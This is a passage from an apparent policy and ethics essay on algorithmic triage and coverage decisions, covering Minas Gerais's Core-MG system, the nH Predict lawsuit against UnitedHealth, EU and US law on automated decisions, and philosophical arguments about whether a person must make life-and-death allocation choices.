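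The bulletin reports a 36% fall in deaths compared with the equivalent period a year earlier, when SUSfácil was in use. If the figure is right, it would far outweigh any single case. But the system's operator made the comparison, and the amount of winter illness and the supply of beds may have differed between the two years. The bulletin doesn't give the number of deaths or specify which patients it includes.

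The size of the fall is a reason for caution. If there were also about 2,500 requests a day a year earlier, then 36% fewer deaths among 80% more requests means that deaths per request fell by about 64% within a month. Better matching of patients to beds is unlikely to have caused such a large fall. Much of it is more likely due to the two systems recording different patients, or recording deaths differently.

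Some patients may have been missing from the new system. On 9 June the city of Juiz de Fora, whose hospitals serve the surrounding region, sued the state. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports the city's claims that data had not transferred properly, that patients were going to distant cities, and that more than 700 people had recently arrived through a route outside the normal one. If that is right, some deaths among those people may not appear in Core-MG's figures. The state's lawyers declined to comment on a pending case. Municipal officials near the city of Passos told Folha da Manhã that beds were slow to come through and that patients were travelling a long way when suitable care was available nearby. But a nurse who handles admissions at a hospital in Juiz de Fora told Agência Minas that the new system was quicker and made it clearer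 who needed priority.

The human rights committee of the state legislature held a hearing on 1 July. *Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas* (2026), a notice published that morning, lists the complaints to be examined, including vacancies that disappeared from the system. Bella Gonçalves, the legislator who requested the hearing, said the state had never presented tests showing the system was safe. A prosecutor, Josely Ramos Pontes, said Core-MG had wrong information about which hospitals could perform which procedures, and that she could not get figures on deaths among patients waiting for a bed. Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor in Belo Horizonte, said the regulating doctors had taken no part in designing the software and received too little training. The state's health council said it had recommended starting in regions with less demand. A health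 workers' union asked the state's auditors to examine the cost, which the union put at 23 million reais.

Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, defended the system and promised to look into the prosecutor's reports. She acknowledged that mid-level staff, who are not doctors, had sometimes done work connected with regulation, but said this was not the current model. Her acknowledgment matters more than anything else said about human review because it came from the state. It weakens the claim that a doctor reassesses every request, though it doesn't show that a non-doctor handled Molina's. The hearing reached no decision, and the other criticisms remain allegations.

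### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The American dispute over nH Predict is about money rather than a shortage of beds. Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private insurers' Medicare Advantage plans. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may need weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, and the insurer decides how long to pay. nH Predict, software from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with records of about six million others.

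In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. His family then paid roughly $150,000 over the next year, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan for the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

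The company could be right about what the tool is for and still have left its staff little room to disagree with its projections. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is about five hours. If the target applied to the average of a case manager's patients, she could give one patient three more days only by taking three days from others. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections. If that is true, a person still made each decision, but agreeing with the software was part of the job.

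The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* explains that this figure refers to appeals, nine out of ten of which the plaintiffs say ended in a reversal. It can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 200 of every 100,000 denials were appealed and 180 were overturned, and we know almost nothing about the other 99,800.

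In 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed nearly 12% of all refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage. Insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. That is still a very bad result for first decisions, whether a person or software made them. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' claims but doesn't prove them.

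In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two continue, including one for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that its clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the case now depends heavily on whether they did. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to disclose the AI's error rates, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. The order doesn't establish that the rates are high, and they will depend partly on what counts as an error. A forecast of a 17-day stay looks accurate if the patient left on day 17, but she may have left then because the insurer stopped paying.

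### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, state her own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Whether a sick person is morally owed a human decision is a separate question.

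Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions merely by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The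 Court reasoned that people would otherwise have no protection, because only the lender would count as having made a decision, and it couldn't explain the formula.

That reasoning fits nH Predict well. A model produces a number, other people formally decide, and the patient cannot find out how the model reached it. If those people worked under a 1% target, a court would have strong evidence that they drew heavily on the forecast. But the GDPR doesn't protect Americans dealing with an American insurer at home, so this shows only how a European court might approach a similar case.

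For a system like Core-MG, the result would depend on facts the state has not published, such as how often regulating doctors change the first classification after reading the file. If they changed a good share, the decision would be theirs, but if they changed one in a thousand, a court might well treat the classification as the decision. Even then, the state could point to a law authorising it and to a substantial public interest, so the article would probably lead to safeguards rather than a ban. Those safeguards would have to be fast, because a right to contest a score does little for someone with septic shock unless a person with authority answers within hours.

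Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. It doesn't require a human to carry out the review, so in principle one program could review another's decision. Congress passed a requirement for human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 22 applies only when the human part of a decision is missing or only a formality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that advise a person who makes the actual decision. It requires testing, record-keeping and oversight for uses it lists as high-risk. These include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", software that dispatches ambulances, and systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare.

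A Core-MG in Europe would very likely count as high-risk. The Act exempts some software that only does preparatory work for a human assessment, and an operator might say a "first classification" is preparatory, but the exemption doesn't apply to profiling, which includes the automated evaluation of a person's health. nH Predict is harder to classify, though a lawyer could argue that it is high-risk because a private Medicare insurer grants and withdraws a public benefit on the government's behalf. Simple formulas such as the American lung score, which produce some of the most consequential rankings, might fall outside the Act altogether, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

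Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The manufacturer must design the system to make this possible. Under Article 26, the hospital or authority that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

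These rules only partly meet the four needs of a real override. They explicitly require authority, but they require time only if "support" includes it. The Act doesn't require a reviewer to have any information beyond what the system used, and it doesn't explicitly protect a reviewer whose manager thinks she disagrees too often. Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence on its own, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. If the claims at the July hearing are right, Core-MG would have failed on training and, while mid-level staff did some of the work, perhaps on competence. A version of nH Predict with a reverse button on every screen could satisfy the manufacturer's duties even if a 1% target discouraged people from pressing it. The best argument against such a target would be that it takes away the authority Article 26 requires.

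None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which include many medical devices (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### American laws on insurers' denials

American legislators have mostly written narrower rules, aimed at insurers that refuse to pay for care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may do that. An insurer's software must also consider the individual patient's history and circumstances, and may not rely only on group data.

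Texas went further in September 2025, when it barred its reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to personally review each denial that involves medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

The Texas wording is the strictest, but it is hard to apply to a forecast. If a case manager sees "17 days" and a doctor later ends the coverage on day 17, a court would have to decide whether the software partly made the decision. Arizona's wording addresses the central question, whether the doctor used her own judgement, but an outsider can hardly tell. A doctor who agrees with the software every time may be following it blindly or may honestly think it is right. Logs of how long she had the file open would help, as would tests of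 whether she catches planted errors. None of the three laws requires an insurer to run such tests.

These laws would also do little for patients like Lokken, who depend on federal rules because the federal law that defeated most of the claims in Minnesota generally overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care on that prediction alone. A qualified professional must also review any denial made on medical grounds. These limits prohibit almost exactly the conduct alleged, but UnitedHealth says it already follows them. The dispute is therefore still about whether a denial rests on the prediction alone if a person has signed it.

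Laws about denial of care fit Core-MG badly, because nobody there refused Molina a bed. Her family's complaint is that she was placed too low in the queue. A ranking can do as much harm as a refusal without producing a decision the patient could appeal. In the American laws, only California's word "delay" comes close to covering this.

### What AI developers require

Companies that sell general-purpose language models set their own conditions. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine, insurance and essential government services. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in December 2024, prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in healthcare, insurance or social welfare unless a human supervises them.

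Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is more specific about who that human should be. In healthcare and insurance, a qualified professional must review the output before anyone acts on it, and Anthropic's customer must disclose that AI was involved. But these requirements apply to products that deal directly with the public. A hospital that used Claude to rank patients for its own staff would apparently be exempt, though patients would have just as much at stake.

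No public evidence shows that either Core-MG or nH Predict runs on any of these companies' models, so the policies probably don't bind either operator. If they did, both operators would say they comply, since Minas Gerais says doctors reassess every request and UnitedHealth says its tool decides nothing. The policies don't set a minimum time for a review, so Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, could say they had reviewed every one. The policies also don't require the reviewer to see the patient or her full record, and they don't protect staff who disagree.

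## Arguments that a person must decide even when the machine is right

Laws and company policies require human review mostly because machines make mistakes. Several philosophers think it would be wrong to let a machine choose who gets a liver or a ventilator even if it made no more mistakes than a hospital's best doctors and was no more biased. Much of their work is about autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human order for each attack. The comparison with hospitals is imperfect, because a weapon kills people who would otherwise live, while a triage system leaves some people without treatment they need. But both cases raise the question of whether it matters that a machine made the choice, even when a good person may have made the same one.

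### Someone who bears the weight

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes the argument that fits hospitals best, because she writes about doctors, judges and others who already have duties to the person they are deciding about. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every patient has a claim to recognition respect, the respect owed to anyone simply as a person.
2. When a decision could cost a patient her life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight, which means understanding what it will do to her, endorsing it and taking responsibility for it.
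3. Only a moral agent can do that, and an AI system is not one.
4. So a hospital that leaves the decision to an AI system fails to respect the patient, even if the decision is correct.

A doctor who only reads out the system's answer has not borne the weight of the decision either. Susienka's complaint therefore differs from the familiar one that nobody is accountable when a machine makes a mistake.

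Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. Carissa Véliz similarly argues, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that algorithms are not moral agents because they cannot feel pleasure or pain, though she admits she can't prove this. Susienka's argument doesn't depend entirely on such claims. Even if a machine could bear the weight of the decision, she says, it would not have a doctor's relationship to the patient, and we might still ask whether the doctor should pass on her duty.

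The claim that respect requires a person to bear the weight of the decision is more doubtful. Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) introduced the term "recognition respect" for taking proper account, when deciding what to do, of the fact that someone is a person. It distinguished this from "appraisal respect", which is admiration for someone's merits. A hospital could show recognition respect when it chooses its rule, by counting every patient's life equally and providing for refusals to be explained and appeals to be heard.

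The Seattle committee's decisions also show that feeling the seriousness of a choice does not ensure respect for the patients. Several members were troubled by having to choose, but they still judged candidates by their savings and churchgoing. In Darwall's terms, they appraised people who were entitled to recognition. Choosing by a formula based on blood results would have been more respectful in at least that way.

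A person may still need to take responsibility for the decision. Suppose two patients are refused a liver for the same good reason. One hears it from a doctor who has studied her file, agrees with the ranking and is willing to answer for it, while the other gets an automatic message. Most people would probably feel that the second patient had been treated badly. But they would mainly be objecting that no person had considered her case and told her the result, which a doctor could do even if a computer had ranked both patients.

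Susienka's argument rules out a system that acts alone, and one that recommends by default if nobody actively endorses the result. It leaves room for a system that informs or ranks, as long as a doctor makes the decision her own. Susienka doubts that reviewers would often do this, because they are under pressure to agree with the system. She quotes Karen Yeung's 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which warns that supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

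Susienka also sets aside decisions made under severe time pressure, so her argument applies more clearly to organ waiting lists and insurers' refusals than to ventilators needed within minutes. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered under biased officials might prefer it.

### What happens to people who stop deciding

Susienka thinks handing decisions to machines also diminishes the people who used to make them. She argues that people's dignity depends partly on taking responsibility for themselves and their society, and that they lose the ability and the will to do this if they rarely practise it. If so, a society that regularly leaves its gravest decisions to machines damages its members' dignity.

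She takes the idea of "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies start to break down when people feel their contribution doesn't matter. She also draws on Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires raises the question of whether to follow it. A doctor who has to apply a rule to the patient in front of her gets a chance to notice that the rule is bad.

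Part of this argument is the empirical claim that people lose skills when they rely on AI, and there is some evidence for it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall, but lost practice is a plausible explanation.

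The claim that discretion makes people question bad rules is weaker. American organ staff had a great deal of discretion and mostly used it to place organs quickly. Dewey wanted every adult to take part in forming the values that people live by. The public exercise that helped set the weights of the American lung score, though flawed, comes closer to this than one doctor choosing between two patients in private.

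This argument gives a hospital some reason to limit every degree of delegation, even a screen that only displays information, because doctors can lose the habit of estimating a patient's chances themselves. It doesn't forbid any particular degree, and the hospital could partly address the concern by having doctors regularly rank patients without the system.

### Whether a machine can make a moral judgement

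Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) made two arguments against autonomous weapons that do not depend on the faults of current technology. John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, sets out one of them in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. A machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could write moral judgement down as a complete set of principles.
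2. Nobody can do that.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues support the second step by citing John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. That is plausible, but the first step has become less convincing. Danaher objected as early as 2015 that a machine might learn from examples without a programmer spelling out the principles. Language models now answer moral questions that nobody wrote a rule for, though whether they exercise moral judgement is still disputed.

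McDowell's point also counts against any fixed rule, whoever applies it. If no code can be complete, the American lung score and a German triage law must be incomplete too, even if a doctor does the arithmetic. The sensible response is to allow an override for cases that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

The other argument by Purves and colleagues would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly:

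1. Anyone who makes a decision about life and death should make it for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine make such a decision, even when it gets the answer right.

One argument uses the example of two soldiers who attack only legitimate targets, one out of racial hatred and the other without any sense that killing is a serious matter. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deployed such soldiers on purpose.

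A doctor might always pick the right patient, but only because doing so improves his unit's survival figures. Something is wrong with this doctor, but it is harder to say how he has wronged the patients he turns away, since a better doctor would have turned away the same ones. Normally we would worry that his motive will lead him to choose wrongly next time, but that worry doesn't apply to a machine we assume is reliable.

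Garry Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies to Purves and colleagues that human soldiers do not always act as they ideally should either. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that Purves and colleagues' argument is unsound. Danaher compares a soldier with good moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It would be strange to prefer the soldier because his reasons are better. Purves and colleagues accept that far fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection.

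*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* challenges the assumption behind these arguments that a machine can really decide but can't be responsible for its decisions. It argues that the machine either carries out decisions people have already made or is an agent in its own right. This distinction is helpful for thinking about hospital systems. When a hospital uses a fixed formula, the reasons behind every ranking are the ones people had for adopting each weight. But if a hospital asks a language model to pick a patient and gives it no rule, the demand for right reasons is most convincing, because nobody has adopted any reason for preferring that patient.

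### Adam and the ethics app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam downloads an app that can reproduce the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

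Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly. Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage repayments, has not, and neither has Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow explains the difference like this:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who remains responsible for it whatever advice she takes and who may later feel remorse.
2. A machine cannot feel remorse, and has no life or character that would let it stand behind its advice.
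3. So a machine can neither make a moral decision nor advise on one with any authority.

Sparrow does not object to getting facts from a machine. Adam could properly ask one about his father's chances of recovery, and the value of the answer would not depend on its source.

The example gets much of its force from Zack being Adam's father, whereas hospitals try to make allocation impersonal. If two transplant coordinators with the same patients and the same rule made different choices because they had led different lives, the patients would have good reason to object. But the people who choose the rule, for example by deciding that urgency should count as much as survival, should take that decision personally and feel remorse if they were careless and patients died because of it.

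Sparrow believes that the people who design or use a machine are responsible for what it does. On this view, a hospital can never excuse itself by saying that the computer decided. It may use a computer to rank patients under a rule that people chose and are prepared to defend, but it should not treat a language model's moral recommendation as settling anything. Sparrow does not always rule out even a system that acts alone, but thinks that being responsible for behaviour nobody could foresee may be a strong reason not to use one when the stakes are high.

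A related argument about war is harder to apply to medicine. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that soldiers waive their right not to be attacked only for other human beings, who cannot pass that permission on to a machine that doesn't understand the value of life. Patients have made no such agreement with their doctors. When a hospital doesn't have enough treatment for everyone, it may turn someone away, ideally under a rule the public has accepted, and the public could also accept a computer applying that rule.

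### When it would be unfair to blame anyone

A responsibility gap is a harm that a machine causes and for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), coined the term for machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have predicted or controlled it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot always do so.
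3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines or face the responsibility gap, and he considered stopping unrealistic. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and considered the designer, the commanding officer and the machine. He was not satisfied with blaming the officer. An army could insist on it, but the officer would sometimes take the entire blame for actions she could not control (passage quoted in Danaher, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, 2017).

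Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens answer in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that someone of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can already distribute responsibility for these weapons. Similarly, before a hospital starts using a system, its medical director could agree to answer for the system's decisions.

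Hospitals already work this way with drugs. Suppose a drug saves many people but kills one patient in 10,000 through a reaction that no test can predict. When someone dies, we ask whether the hospital had good reason to use the drug, warned its patients, watched for reactions and compensated the family, rather than insisting that a particular nurse is guilty.

The medical director's promise would secure an explanation, an apology and compensation. It can't make her guilty of a mistake she took every reasonable step to prevent, so in one sense the gap in responsibility remains. But medicine has always involved harm that was nobody's fault, and it isn't obvious that each such harm is a moral failure. A more practical worry is that she would become the hospital's scapegoat unless she had the power to suspend the system.

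The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes a different remedy, which is to build military robots that can interpret and respond to human blame. Such robots might be easier to correct, but a bereaved family would be unlikely to accept an apology from one.

Many hospital systems don't leave the kind of gap Matthias described. Anyone can predict what MELD will do with a set of blood results. The designers of the British liver score could have found its cancer error by testing it, so it is fair to hold them responsible for missing it. More often, responsibility is hard to assign because so many people are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible for a failure. If Core-MG did rank Rebeca Molina too low, the cause could lie with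 the laboratory that built it, the officials who introduced it, the staff who entered her details or the doctors who reviewed them. Naming a responsible person in advance helps most in cases like this.

The responsibility gap is therefore an objection to letting a system act alone when reasonable testing cannot reveal how it will behave. It is not an objection to a system that ranks patients or makes recommendations if a doctor can really override it, because she can then fairly be held responsible for the result. If she can override it only in name, holding her responsible would be as unfair as holding Sparrow's officer responsible.

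### A judgement about one patient

Susienka also objects to how an AI system reaches its answer. She writes that a patient deserves a judgement of her own case, "not a report about people like me". An AI system works from statistics about other people, so it seems that it can't give the patient such a judgement.

But a surgeon who tells a patient she will probably survive an operation also relies on what happened to earlier patients. Susienka says that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability. If that were true, a patient would have no reason to prefer an operation that 90% of people survive to one that only 10% survive.

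The law offers a better defence of her view. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. There is a 50.1% chance that he got in without paying, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems unjust to make him pay because of what other people did.

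This probably does not carry over to triage. The court would be accusing the spectator of something, but a hospital does not accuse patients of anything by refusing them a ventilator. The court can also dismiss the case if the evidence is poor, whereas a hospital with one ventilator and three patients has to turn two away however little it knows.

Susienka says she would not want to be judged by such things as her zip code, her parents' actions, or the statistical likelihood that she would never recover. The first two would be objectionable even if a doctor used them, unless they revealed something about her illness. But a doctor ought to consider the third. A patient can reasonably demand that the hospital use facts that bear on her condition, correct any that are wrong, and look for important ones missing from the standard record. People have an advantage over machines in finding those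 missing facts, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg.

Whether a system meets these demands doesn't depend on how much a hospital delegates to it. A system that only informs a doctor could fail to meet them by using the patient's postcode, while one that acted alone could largely meet them if patients could add new facts and get a new result in time.

### A right to a human decision

If patients are owed a human decision, perhaps they should be able to insist on one. Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, most likely those concerning liberty, health and close relationships. She leaves the exact boundaries to public debate. She cites John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq as supporters of such a right, but Huq's article mostly argues against it.

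Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that we care about how people reach decisions as well as about the results. He says a patient may not mind whether a cancer diagnosis comes from a doctor or a machine, provided it is accurate. But he thinks we would lose something important if a robot replaced a human judge in sentencing criminals, even if the robot's sentences were less biased.

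In triage, estimating that patient C has a 70% chance of surviving on the ventilator is like making a diagnosis, while deciding that her larger gain in survival matters more than A's longer future is more like sentencing someone, although nobody has done anything wrong. Tasioulas's distinction suggests that people should make the second decision. If they have already made it openly by adopting a rule, most of what remains at the bedside is diagnosis. The right would then forbid a language model from choosing without a rule, but it would be a much weaker objection to a computer that ranks patients under one.

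In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Huq considered whether a right to have a human make the state's decisions could be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and being given reasons, by the claim that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individual, or by harmful effects on others. He concluded that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He thinks that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

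Huq is clearly right about Black patients whose risk of death SOFA overestimated. They needed a better score, and a doctor applying the same score would not have helped them. But the right he proposes offers little to a patient who accepts that the forecast is accurate and objects that no person considered her case. Tasioulas and Susienka think she has lost something, while Huq doubts that this loss can support a general right.

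A right that people can waive also works badly when they are competing for the same thing. Susienka would let a defendant choose an AI judge, and that choice need not affect the next defendant. But if two patients need the same ventilator, and one wants the computer to decide who gets it while the other wants a doctor to decide, the hospital cannot satisfy them both when the computer and the doctor disagree. A community has to settle on one procedure for everybody, and some people will get a procedure they did not want.

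### Twenty more survivors

More patients may also die if a person decides. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 620 survive if a computer chooses who is treated and 600 survive if doctors choose. No trial has shown such a difference in triage, but it is plausible because formulas often predict better than experts.

The computer and the doctors would not save all the same people. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 560 live whoever chooses, 60 live only if the computer chooses, 40 live only if the doctors choose, and 340 die either way. If the hospital keeps the doctors, the 60 could object that they are dying so that a person can make the decision. The hospital could only answer that having a person decide about all 1,000 patients is worth it, since it couldn't claim that the doctors are more accurate or less biased.

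If the hospital uses the computer, the 40 have a complaint too. But anyone who accepts the tie-breaking argument against Taurek will balance 40 of these claims against the other 40, which leaves 20 people whose deaths still need a justification. By having people decide, the hospital in effect gives up one life for every 50 decisions. That looks like Oregon's problem with tooth-capping, where enough small benefits together outweighed a life.

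A defender of human decisions can answer that respect for people sometimes matters more than saving the most lives, and that societies already act on this view. Even the people who run transplant systems do so. In many countries, they will not take organs from a dead person whose family refuses, although patients on the waiting list die as a result.

The comparison is imperfect because when a family refuses to donate organs, the people who die on the waiting list are not the ones whose wishes are respected, whereas here the same 1,000 patients are both respected and put at risk. A patient who knows nothing particular about her own case has a 62% chance of survival if the computer decides and a 60% chance if the doctors do. If every patient would prefer the higher chance, it is hard to see how the hospital respects them by refusing to use the computer.

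Probably not every patient would choose the computer. People sometimes choose a hospital near their family over a distant one with slightly better results, and some might give up two points to have a person decide. Most people's answer would surely depend on the size of the difference. Few would object to keeping the doctors if 600 patients survived with them and 601 with the computer, but keeping them would be very hard to defend if the computer saved 800. Purves and colleagues allow for this kind of weighing, and so does Susienka. Sparrow takes a similar position on weapons in *Robots and respect*. He grants that the case for letting machines choose targets is stronger than critics usually admit, but still thinks there is something wrong with letting them.

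Defenders of human decisions can also demand good evidence that the difference is real. A trial would need about 9,300 patients under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 62% and 60%. The total, about 18,600 patients, is roughly 15 times the size of the Swedish ambulance trial.

A hospital might avoid most of the conflict by having the computer rank the patients and a doctor make the final decision, because the 20 additional deaths result from the doctors' worse ranking. The doctor would study each case, endorse the ranking or change it, and explain the result to the patient. If the doctors' changes save 8 people who would have died but lose 12 who would have lived, 616 survive. Leaving the decision to doctors then results in 4 additional deaths instead of 20, or one for every 250 decisions.

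Susienka might reply that a doctor who nearly always agrees with a computer is not really deciding. That is true if she signs without reading. But doctors rely on laboratory results they cannot check and still take responsibility for the treatment. A doctor can likewise rely on a ranking if she knows why it is reliable and looks for what it has missed. The hospital could reduce the remaining loss by letting her change the ranking only when she has information the computer lacks. Each patient who went without treatment would still have a doctor who had read the patient's file and could explain why she had found no reason to change the ranking.

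## The principle that a tool serves people and does not select among them

One objection to letting a machine rank patients applies even if a doctor checks every ranking. On this view, tools exist to serve people, and a tool that ranks patients no longer serves those at the bottom. French and European lawmakers, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the Vatican have all written something close to this. But most of the legal texts mention only serving people and leave open whether a tool may also select among them.

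### From every citizen to mankind

The legal wording began in France after *Le Monde* reported in March 1974 on SAFARI, a government project that would have identified everyone by their social security number. Vitalis explained in *Informatique et liberté* that people feared officials could combine a person's school, military, medical, tax and work records once every department used the same number. In a June 1975 declaration, quoted in a Sénat paper from the debate, the French Communist Party said that computing must be "at the service of citizens" and must not harm their freedoms or private lives.

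Parliament changed one detail of Article 1, replacing "citizens" with "every citizen". *Act n°78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), the English text from the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA), begins the article with "Information technology should be at the service of every citizen." The French original, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), has *doit*, which is closer to "must" than "should". Parliament's change may have been only a matter of style, but it matters for a waiting list. It is harder to claim that a list designed to get the most years of life out of 100 livers serves the person in place 101 than that it serves citizens as a body.

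As first passed, the French Parliament's *Loi n° 78-17 du 6 janvier 1978* (1978) also barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, and barred public offices and companies from basing one on such a profile alone. This fell well short of a ban on ranking. A score based on blood results doesn't assess behaviour, although the Seattle committee's questions about character would have come close. The consolidated text includes a right, added in 2016, for everyone to decide and control how others use their personal data.

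Recital 4 of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), states more broadly that the processing of personal data "should be designed to serve mankind", and adds that data protection is not an absolute right. A system that saves more patients overall fits that description, even if it does nothing for the patient it ranks last. The AI Act's Recital 6, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, describes AI as "a tool for people" whose ultimate aim is to increase human well-being. The Act regulates emergency triage systems as high-risk instead of banning them, so its drafters evidently thought that a tool for people could sort people. Recitals are not binding, and they only help to interpret the binding articles, as ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* explains.

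### What Weizenbaum ruled out

Weizenbaum, who taught at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they could, including any that involve "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" and any with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee.

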